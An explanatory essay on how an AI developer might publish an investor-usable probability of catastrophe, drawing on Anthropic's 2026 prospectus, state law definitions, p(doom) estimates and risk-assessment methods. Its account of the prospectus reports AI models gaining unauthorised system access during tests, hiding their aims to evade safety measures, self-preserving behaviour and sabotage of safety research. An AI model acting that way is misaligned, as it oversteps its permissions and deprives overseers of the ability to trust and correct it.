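# Whether an AI company can publish a probability of catastrophe that investors can use

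## How catastrophic risk entered an AI company's share prospectus

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the documents for that sale, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere given a personal estimate of 10% to 25% for the chance that AI destroys humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). AI safety, securities law and corporate finance all bear on whether a developer could publish such a probability in a form that shareholders could use.

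A company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, before it can offer shares to the American public. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its managers and its owners for potential investors. The first public version often leaves the price blank, and the company completes and corrects it through numbered amendments until the SEC declares the registration effective. The prospectus includes a risk factors section, which describes what could make the investment lose value. Once listed, the company must publish an annual report with its own risk factors section, so it reconsiders any warning about catastrophe every year.

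A share is a claim on part of what a company will earn for its owners, and its price is what buyers will pay for that claim today. Past results matter mainly as evidence of those future earnings. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but Ro (2026), in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*, pointed out that this does little to settle what the company is worth, because a valuation depends more on expected future earnings. The price should therefore reflect anything that could cut those earnings off, in proportion to how likely it is and how much it would destroy.

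Expected loss combines the two by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by the loss it would cause, then adding the results. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance over the next year of an accident that would cost it $20 billion, the expected loss is 0.01 × $20 billion, or $200 million. A 10% chance of a $2 billion accident gives the same expected loss, though many owners would prefer that risk because the larger accident would take a fifth of the company's value at once. A one-in-a-million chance of total ruin gives an expected loss of only $100,000. An investor told only that an accident "could" happen cannot tell which of these three risks the company faces.

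### From a confidential draft to the first day of trading

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, which let the regulator review the text before the public saw it. The company had not yet set a share price or the number of shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed it as one of three American companies that might go public that year at more than $1 trillion, a valuation no company had ever reached in an initial public offering (IPO) on a US exchange. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, went first. It priced its shares at $135 in June, valuing the company at $1.77 trillion, according to Ro. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was also preparing a listing.

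Lawyers handled the wording of the risk factors through the summer. It became a public issue in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%. A commentary in The State of AI argued that discussing existential risk had carried unusually little downside for Anthropic, because it helped the company stand out from its competitors. With the share offering, Anthropic would soon have to state its beliefs in a document that its officers and directors sign.

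Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the law firms on the two listings, Wilson Sonsini for Anthropic and Cooley and Wachtell for OpenAI, would word a disclosure of catastrophic risk, and offered a satirical draft. In one mock risk factor, a "Calamity Calibration Committee" of the board continues to assess how likely the end of the world is, but the draft does not include the committee's conclusions.

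By the end of the month, Reuters had seen an early draft of Anthropic's real prospectus, with about 80 pages of risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October and amended it three times in the next four weeks. The last amendment, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) priced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83 each.

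Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, including SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, then used their full option to buy more shares. This brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November, or about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

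So investors who had been given the warning bought more shares, at a higher price, than the company had proposed two days before trading. This is weak evidence of what they thought about catastrophe, because a share price combines all their expectations about revenue, computing costs and competitors, and nobody can separate out the effect of a rare disaster.

### What Anthropic wrote about catastrophe

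The risk factors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) begin on page 26. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of them out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. The section runs to 69,800 words, which Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared with 50,400 for the next longest among selected technology offerings and 15,600 for Meta. Length is a poor measure of candour about catastrophe, because many of those pages concern ordinary business problems such as keeping staff, depending on a few large customers and paying for computing power.

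ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces in full the filing's central sentence on catastrophic risk. In it, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, could pose catastrophic or existential risks, especially if someone misuses or weaponises it or lets it run with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic then describes one way this could happen. AI systems are gaining the ability to act with less human oversight, and they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The company gives three possible causes: a mismatch between the system's aims and human intentions, a mistake in specifying its objective, or self-preserving behaviour.

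Anthropic was blunter about misuse. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to build chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects future models to demonstrate them too. It called its safeguards against this incomplete and possibly outdated, and said people have already got round them. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, which Mills summarised, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the task they had been given.

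Anthropic also admits that its models can now get round some of its safety methods more easily, for instance by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also says that the models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect misalignment. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights a related passage, on flaws in current models that could "propagate into the next versions" and compound in ways that are hard to notice. A probability of catastrophe would rest partly on measurements of alignment. If these are getting worse, an honest estimate should have a wider range each year, even if the middle of the range doesn't change.

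Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry together, could cover it. Insurers normally price the risk of rare disasters. Where they will not write a policy, investors have no premium from which to estimate a probability.

Anthropic also told investors that it could be harmed by a disaster it had no part in. A serious incident "involving any frontier AI", in the phrase Ortutay quoted, might lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation of every developer. The filing does not name the two risks involved. Company-attributable risk is the probability of a catastrophe to which the company's own models materially contribute. Industry-wide risk, which is at least as large, is the probability of a catastrophe caused by any developer's AI. Anthropic's shareholders are exposed to both, so if the company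 published a single percentage, it would have to specify which risk it was estimating.

The passages on catastrophe that these reports reproduce give no probability, time horizon, number of deaths or sum of money. They describe the harm to investors in a stock phrase, to the effect that such events could adversely affect the business. They also set no threshold for what counts as "catastrophic". Putting a probability on catastrophe requires defining it as mass harm above a stated level of deaths or damage, with human extinction as the extreme case. A reader could take Anthropic's sentence to mean a cyberattack that costs $10 billion or human extinction.

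The company gave specific figures for other items. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing, citing the first amendment to the S-1. Those figures come from contracts, and a catastrophe has no contract to supply one, but companies also put numbers on events that have not happened. Most commonly, they estimate how a hypothetical change in interest rates would affect their income. The calculation can be simple. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who reviewed the S-1 at length, put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. If all of it earned a short-term interest rate (an assumption made here for simplicity), a fall of one percentage point would reduce annual income by about $1.3 billion.

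| | Fall in interest rates (illustration) | Catastrophe (passages quoted in the press) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Rates drop by one percentage point | "Catastrophic or existential risks", no threshold |
| Exposure | $131 billion on hand | No figure |
| Effect on the company | About $1.3 billion less income a year | Could adversely affect the business |
| Probability | None needed | None given |

The bottom row is easy to overlook. The interest-rate calculation contains no forecast of interest rates.

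### Candid by one standard, muted by another

Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning" and its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite impression. The first of ten takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that existential risk comes up "briefly only in the passive voice", that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as a prosaic engineering matter, and that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz also took the core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and took the company to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

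Mills compared Anthropic with other companies selling shares, and none of the others warns of anything like this. Mowshowitz compared the prospectus with what people at Anthropic say when they are not selling shares, and found a clear gap. Hubinger wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the prospectus this became concerns that "have been raised", by people within the organisation among others. Anthropic did not name them or say whether management agrees. The complaint about the passive voice fits that sentence well, but it fits the passage on weapons less well, because there Anthropic wrote in the first person about what its models had already shown they could do. The company was vaguer about what it feared than about what it had observed, which is probably to be expected in a document written by lawyers. This is also a problem for anybody who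 wants a probability of extinction, because that estimate depends almost entirely on what people fear and has very little observation behind it.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected instead that the document says little about risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Risk factors do cover only shareholders' losses, which can differ greatly from other people's. Suppose a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage. Its shareholders can lose at most $100 billion, and other people bear the rest. An expected loss calculated for investors would leave out at least nine-tenths of the harm.

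SpaceX is a useful comparison because it also sells a large AI model, Grok. Its AI risk factors include a warning that Grok modes named "Spicy" and "Unhinged" raise the risk of explicit content, misinformation and damage to the company's reputation. These harms may be expensive, but they are familiar, and lawsuits involving other companies give some idea of what they cost. OpenAI appears not to have made a prospectus public by early December 2026, so its wording cannot be compared.

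### A threshold that Anthropic said it had met

Between the first public version and the sale, one safety statement in the prospectus changed twice. It concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules that call for stronger precautions at certain levels of AI capability. One threshold in the policy is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the first amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this definition. In the second, on 10 November, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met. It said it based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current models.

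The day before, Anthropic had published the system card (the technical and safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner noted that both statements can be true, since the system card assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus took in the progress Anthropic expected from later models. An investor who saw only one would still have got the wrong idea.

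This episode is the closest the filing comes to disclosing a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic had defined an event in advance with a numerical threshold (a doubling). It judged that event using forecasts as well as data, told investors the basis in a sentence, and revised the statement within eight days when its view changed. A company can evidently do all this in a securities filing and still complete a record offering nine days later. But the statement was a yes or a no, without a probability, and faster research is not itself a catastrophe. Anthropic also cautioned in the same risk factors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. The two answers of 9 and 10 November also show how much the answer depends on whether a model or a company is being assessed.

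### The proposal in outline

To go further and give investors something they could calculate with, a developer would need to define the event, state a probability for it, and connect that probability to earnings in a sensitivity table. The event might be that, within the next twelve months, the company's own models materially contribute to an incident that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage. A sensitivity table shows how earnings, cash flow or value would change under stated hypothetical changes in one input.

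In a hypothetical disclosure with invented figures, the company expects to earn $20 billion next year if no catastrophic event occurs. If one does occur, it expects fines, lost customers and suspended products to reduce those earnings by $15 billion.

| Probability of the event within the year | Expected loss of earnings | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $15 million | $19.985 billion |
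| 1% | $150 million | $19.85 billion |
| 5% | $750 million | $19.25 billion |

The arithmetic is the same as for the accident in the first example. The $15 billion and the percentages are all estimates, and doubling the $15 billion would double the middle column. One year's earnings are only a small part of what a shareholder owns, so a table of company value would look different, and much worse for an event that ends the company.

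A company could publish this table without saying which row it believes. Interest-rate disclosures work the same way, in that the company states what a change in rates would do and leaves the forecasting to readers, who can look up the forecast implied by bond prices. No comparable price exists for a catastrophe to which one developer's models contribute. The people with the most evidence about it work for the developer, so a table without their estimate would leave investors to supply the number they are least able to work out themselves.

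## Which catastrophe the probability refers to

A developer that wanted to give investors its own estimate would first have to settle what it was estimating. "The probability of catastrophe" has no value until somebody fixes five things:

1. Severity: how many deaths, or how much damage, make an event a catastrophe.
2. Whose AI: the company's own models, or any developer's.
3. Causation: how large a part the AI has to play in the harm.
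4. Period: the dates between which the harm has to happen.
5. Assumptions: which safeguards and regulation the estimate takes for granted.

Changing one of these can raise or lower the probability tenfold. Most public estimates are p(doom) figures, a person's informal probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. None of those quoted below specifies all five.

### From fifty deaths to everyone

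The lowest numerical thresholds here come from American state law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 for "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives two alternative thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost. A single incident must cause the harm, and the company's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to it.

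The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that costs $5 billion probably falls outside the definition if criminals closely supervise the model throughout, and so do a thousand deaths in a thousand separate incidents. The legislature also excluded lost share value from property damage. Without that exclusion, a bad week on the stock market could count as a catastrophe. Anthropic closed its first day of trading worth about $1.3 trillion, so an 8% fall would erase more than $100 billion.

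Even within SB 53, the definition varies. In the transparency rules it covers only frontier models, but in the whistleblower rules it covers any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). If a smaller model from the same company helped to kill 60 people, that could therefore count under the whistleblower rules but not under the transparency rules. The threshold of 50 people also has no scientific basis. An earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

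New York adopted the same thresholds, three forms and exclusion of share value in its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

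The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, sets no such number. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* instead specifies four "systemic risks" for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers do have to report even a single death within ten days of learning that their model directly or indirectly led to it, but that rule covers incidents that have already happened. A company that used the EU's categories would therefore have to add its own threshold before it could give a probability for any of them.

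Researchers have used much higher thresholds for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about harms between late 2025 and late 2030. Harm counted as "catastrophic" if it involved, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The next level down covers up to 1 million deaths and losses of $100 million to $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level as the paper describes them.

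| Definition | People | Damage | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | None |
| EU code of practice | No number | No number | None |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion of financial loss | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
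| Extinction | Everyone | Not applicable | Varies with the speaker |

The death count and the dollar amount in each threshold don't represent equal harm. The dollar amount works out to $20 million per death in California's threshold and $100,000 per death in the survey's, so the survey's dollar amount is by far easier to reach than its death count. One expert might be thinking of a cyberattack on banks and another of a pandemic, and the average of their estimates would describe neither. Saeri and colleagues concede that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold nearer 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

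A company could publish separate probabilities for more than 50 deaths, more than 1 million deaths and extinction. Theobability should never rise with the threshold, because every extinction is also an event with more than 50 deaths. Readers could use this rule to check quickly for mistakes.

### What Amodei and Hubinger estimated

Dario Amodei's best-known estimate is 10% to 25%, which the press has described as the chance that AI destroys humanity. In September 2025 he put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That could include a permanent dictatorship, or a collapse that most people survive. Neither estimate gives a date by which the catastrophe would happen.

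On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger was more exact in a reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation, writing of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". This gives a lower bound on the probability of extinction by about September 2036. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which leaves a little over four years. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years, but gave no number. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three and summarised them as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which is Coxon's period, not Hubinger's.

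Other well-known estimates have similar gaps. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the probability of extinction as 10% to 20% according to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, and up to 20% according to Elon Musk. It calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe and says that a 10% p(doom) inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, a reader shouldn't treat the 10% as the result of a calculation.

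Low figures are just as hard to interpret. Someone who puts the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone by 2032 at one in a million may doubt that highly capable AI will exist by then, that it could seize power, or that it would then kill everyone. An investor would want to know which, because an AI takeover that left most people alive could still end the company.

### Why Hubinger also calls the risk low

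Hubinger added that "the risk from present models is low", citing Anthropic's latest risk report. That report is the company's published assessment of catastrophic risk from its models and is separate from its financial filings. Hubinger's worry, as quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, was superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from AI that improves itself.

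The two statements concern different events, so somebody can hold both without contradiction. The figure above 10% covers AI in general over ten years, including systems that nobody has built yet. The low figure is about models that exist now, and the risk report behind it covers Anthropic's own models.

The risk reports narrow the event further. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. They considered only models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025, and only misaligned actions that a model takes autonomously, so the estimate excludes a terrorist's use of Claude. They assessed actions that substantially contribute to a *later* catastrophe, so it is unclear which year's estimate should include the risk. Suppose a model sabotages safety research in 2026, and its successor causes a disaster in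 2034. A company could justify leaving this out of its 2026 figure because nobody had died yet, and out of its 2034 figure because it had retired the model.

Readers confuse AI in general with one company's AI. Responding to the same posts, Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that representatives of an American company were claiming to be building what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction. Hubinger's figure was for "AI", with no developer named. But the confusion is easy to understand, because Hubinger's next sentence was about Anthropic trying its best and "we" having no plan.

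Anthropic's prospectus has the same ambiguity. The passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) attribute existential risk to "advanced AI" and give a milder warning about the risk that "our models cause harm".

### From a decade to a year, and from the industry to one company

A company that reports annually needs an annual hazard, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For a total probability *p* over the *n* years:

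1 − *p* = (1 − *h*)^*n*, so *h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

In an invented example, the industry-wide probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage is 10% over ten years. The annual hazard is then 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low because each later year's hazard applies only if the earlier years passed without the event.

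The annual risk implied by a probability of catastrophe depends heavily on the period it covers. Combining Hubinger's minimum of 10% with Coxon's period, which runs to the end of 2030, implies a risk of about 2.4% a year. Amodei's 25% has no date attached, and implies about 2.8% a year if it covers ten years but about 0.4% a year if it runs to 2100.

If one company's models materially contribute to 30% of such catastrophes, the annual hazard attributable to that company is 0.3 × 1.05%, or about 0.31%. Over the ten years, the attributable probability is 3%, counting only the first catastrophe.

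Hubinger's two statements give reason to doubt that the hazard is constant. If present models are fairly safe and the danger comes from later ones, the hazard starts low and rises. A hypothetical hazard of 0.1% a year for five years and then about 2% a year for the next five also adds up to 10%.

| Illustration (invented figures) | Industry-wide, first year | One company, first year | Industry-wide, ten years | One company, ten years |
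|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.05% | 0.31% | 10% | 3% |
| Hazard rises after year five | 0.1% | 0.03% | 10% | 3% |

On the second path, a company could truthfully report 0.03% for the coming year while its own researchers spoke of 10%. A twelve-month figure alone would therefore mislead investors who plan to hold the shares for longer, so a company should also publish a figure for a longer period.

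The 30% is the weakest number in the calculation. Market share is a poor guide to it, because a model with few customers might be the most dangerous. For the scenario that worries Hubinger, the share is closer to the chance that this company builds the first superintelligence. Different companies' shares can also add up to more than 100%, because an attacker might plan with one developer's model and write code with another's. An investor who added every company's published figure would then overstate the risk for the industry.

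### What the estimate takes for granted

Saeri and colleagues asked experts about a future in which organisations and governments carry on as they are, and one in which they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% in the first and 12% in the second. The researchers deliberately kept the descriptions brief and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

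Other warnings depend on a condition. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expected that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment," people would permanently lose control of it. Calculating the overall probability of this outcome also requires the probability of the condition. Using invented figures, if the condition had a 20% chance of coming true, and loss of control had a 60% chance under that condition, the probability of losing control this way would be 12%. Quoting only the 60% would make the danger look five times as large.

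A company has an incentive to estimate the risk on the assumption that its safeguards work as designed, but most of the danger may lie in the cases where they don't. A useful figure would start from present safeguards and law and include the chance that either fails.

### Cases that strain the definition

Thieves might copy a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and use them to attack a power grid. The attack can count under SB 53 even though the company never offered them the model, because the law's definition includes a developer's "storage" of a model. The EU code requires developers to report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it, even if nobody has yet been harmed. A company-attributable figure should also include theft, since thieves who have the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

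Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to modify and copy, so harm from a downloaded copy can count against the original developer. If another firm altered the copy, both firms may have materially contributed to the harm. Because the original developer cannot recall downloaded copies, its hazard for 2030 would include every model it had released since 2026, and might stay above zero even after it stopped building AI.

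The company-attributable figure leaves out catastrophes caused by a rival's models, though one could bring the backlash against every developer that Anthropic's prospectus warns of. At the constant hazard above, catastrophes involving only other developers' models have a probability of about 0.73% a year. If half of them led to a general shutdown, shareholders would face a further risk of 0.37% a year, more than the 0.31% from their own company's models. The practical reason to publish both figures is that the company's own figure alone would omit the larger risk.

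Harm that would have happened anyway is harder to handle, because there are two sensible ways to measure the company's risk. It can count the catastrophes its model would contribute to, or estimate how much lower the risk would be if the company did not exist. Suppose its model has a 3% chance of contributing to a catastrophe over ten years, but if the company closed and its customers moved to rivals, the industry-wide risk over that period would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. The first measure gives 3%, and the second gives half a percentage point. A company that thought itself safer than its rivals could even get a negative number on the second measure. A company could plausibly hold that view, since Coxon described people at Anthropic as believing that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves.

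The first measure is more useful to investors because customers and regulators will react to the model that was involved. California's legislature took a similar view, but it excluded information that people could get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contained the same instructions, but not to a rival's chatbot.

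A company could count an event in its published probability and still dispute in court that it was legally at fault. New York's RAISE Act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible. The company would be wise to state next to the figure that counting an event does not admit fault for it.

### An early template

In an online discussion among people interested in AI safety, one participant proposed that every AI lab keep a page on its website stating its views on the risk, and link to it whenever the lab used the word "catastrophe". The participant wrote a sample page with made-up numbers. It listed a risk of around 10%, in the view of the lab's leadership, of AI killing over 1 billion people, and a risk of around 3% of an AI from that lab doing so in the next five years. It also included figures for an AI takeover (10%) and terrorism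 with AI assistance (3%).

The template correctly separates AI in general from the lab's own AI, which is the most neglected part. But the 10% figure for AI in general has no time period, while the 3% figure for the lab's AI covers five years, so a reader cannot divide one by the other to find the lab's share. It is also unclear whether an AI "originating from" a lab includes a stolen or altered copy. The template also omits its assumptions about safeguards.

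Another participant objected that a lab that published such a page would lose business to competitors that dismissed the danger, and might attract regulators to itself alone. Someone replied that Amodei had publicly given a figure of about 25% without any obvious loss of customers. Under the original proposal, labs could publish at the same time, though this might raise antitrust problems.

With the gaps filled, and with the invented figures from the constant-hazard example, the statement might read:

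> We estimate a 0.3% probability that a model we developed will materially contribute to a single incident in 2027 that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $10 billion of property damage, excluding lost share value. We count stolen, copied and modified versions of our models. For models from all developers, including ours, we estimate 1%. Over the ten years from 2027, we estimate 3% for our models and 10% for all developers' models. All four estimates are based on the safeguards we operate today and the laws now in force, and include the chance that these fail.

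## Building the probability from a model of how harm happens

Every figure in that statement is made up, and a company that wanted real ones would have no past AI catastrophes to count. Engineers have the same problem with reactors and spacecraft, which almost never fail disastrously. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which works out the chance of a disaster from the chances of the smaller events that would lead to it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) dates the method's rise to the Apollo space programme and lists nuclear power and chemical manufacturing among the industries that adopted it.

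The method has six steps:

1. List the scenarios, meaning the separate ways in which the event could happen.
2. Break each scenario into a chain of events, all of which have to occur.
3. Give each link a conditional probability, the chance that it occurs if every earlier link has occurred.
4. Multiply along the chain, then multiply by the number of times a year that somebody starts it.
5. Add the scenarios together.
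6. Replace the single numbers with ranges, and work out the range of the total.

### One scenario, with invented numbers

The earlier example was a catastrophe involving the company's own models, with at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. In one scenario, criminals use a model to cut off a region's electricity.

| Link | Illustration (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year with this company's model | 10 |
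| The attackers get substantial help despite the safeguards | 20% |
| With that help, they break into a grid operator's network | 10% |
| Once inside, they reach the equipment that controls the power | 10% |
| With that control, they do at least $10 billion of damage | 5% |

The four percentages multiply to 0.0001, or one chance in 10,000 per attempt. Ten attempts a year make it about 0.1% a year.

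Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose one network in ten is so badly defended that attackers always get in and reach the controls, while the other nine keep them out. Across all networks, the chance of a break-in is 10%, and so is the chance of reaching the controls. Multiplying the two gives 1%, but the true chance of both is 10%, because an attacker who gets in must be in one of the badly defended networks.

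A tenfold error in the probability of any one link changes the scenario's probability tenfold. The last link has the least evidence behind it, since nobody has seen such an attack. If its probability is 50% instead of 5%, the scenario's probability rises to about 1% a year, and if it is 0.5%, the scenario's falls to 0.01%.

The effect on the total depends on the other scenarios. Say the company puts biological weapons at 0.05% a year, attacks with stolen copies of its models at 0.03%, and harm that a model causes on its own initiative at 0.02%. The blackout adds 0.1%, for a total of 0.2%. The company has to keep the scenarios separate, or a blackout caused with a stolen model would count twice. Raising that one link tenfold increases the total to 1.1%. If a catastrophe would cost the company $15 billion of earnings, as in the first illustration, the expected loss rises from $30 million to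 $165 million.

A company unsure about the last link might consider 0.5%, 5% and 50% equally likely. The blackout scenario then has a probability of 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, and the average is 0.37%. Expected loss depends on that average, so a company that multiplied only its best guesses would understate the scenario's probability almost fourfold. When many links are uncertain, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every link, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to get a range of results.

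### What happened when the nuclear industry tried it

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which modelled one reactor at Surry in Virginia and one at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The team drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They estimated how often a safety system would fail by drawing fault trees, which trace the failure back to particular pumps, valves and human mistakes.

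The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a nuclear reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year. Its summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with that from falling meteorites, and estimated that the probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

In 1978, reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC that they could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed its error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were thin, and the study did not adequately model human behaviour or single causes that disable several systems at once. Both were involved in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, when a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables and disabled several safety systems. A model that treats those systems as independent multiplies their small failure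 probabilities together, so it can underestimate the chance that they all fail at once.

The reviewers still thought event trees and fault trees were sound, and wanted the NRC to use them more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had ranked small coolant leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk, and that ranking held up much better than its estimate of the overall risk.

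The NRC kept the method but became more careful with the total risk figures. It started a programme to analyse precursors, the minor incidents that complete part of a chain of events leading to an accident. It later had plant operators search their own reactors for weak points, and published a new risk study of five plants in 1990. Under a policy from 1995, it uses the results alongside older engineering rules, such as the requirement for backup systems. Much of the everyday use is to compare a plant's estimated risk with and without a proposed change.

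The world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by 2011. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect about 0.7 core melts in that time. There had been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough because the study covered two American designs and not the Soviet one at Chernobyl. But the same tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, which is the kind of dependence the Lewis review had raised concerns about.

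An AI developer would be starting from a worse position than Rasmussen, who at least had failure records for pumps and valves.

### From a test score to a sum of money

SaferAI, a research organisation, has done the most detailed work of this kind on AI, starting with a single step in the path to harm. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal gang would be to develop and deploy malware successfully with an AI model's help. They described the model by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a benchmark (standard test) of 40 hacking challenges. The starting figure without AI was 25%. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% for a model that had mastered the benchmark.

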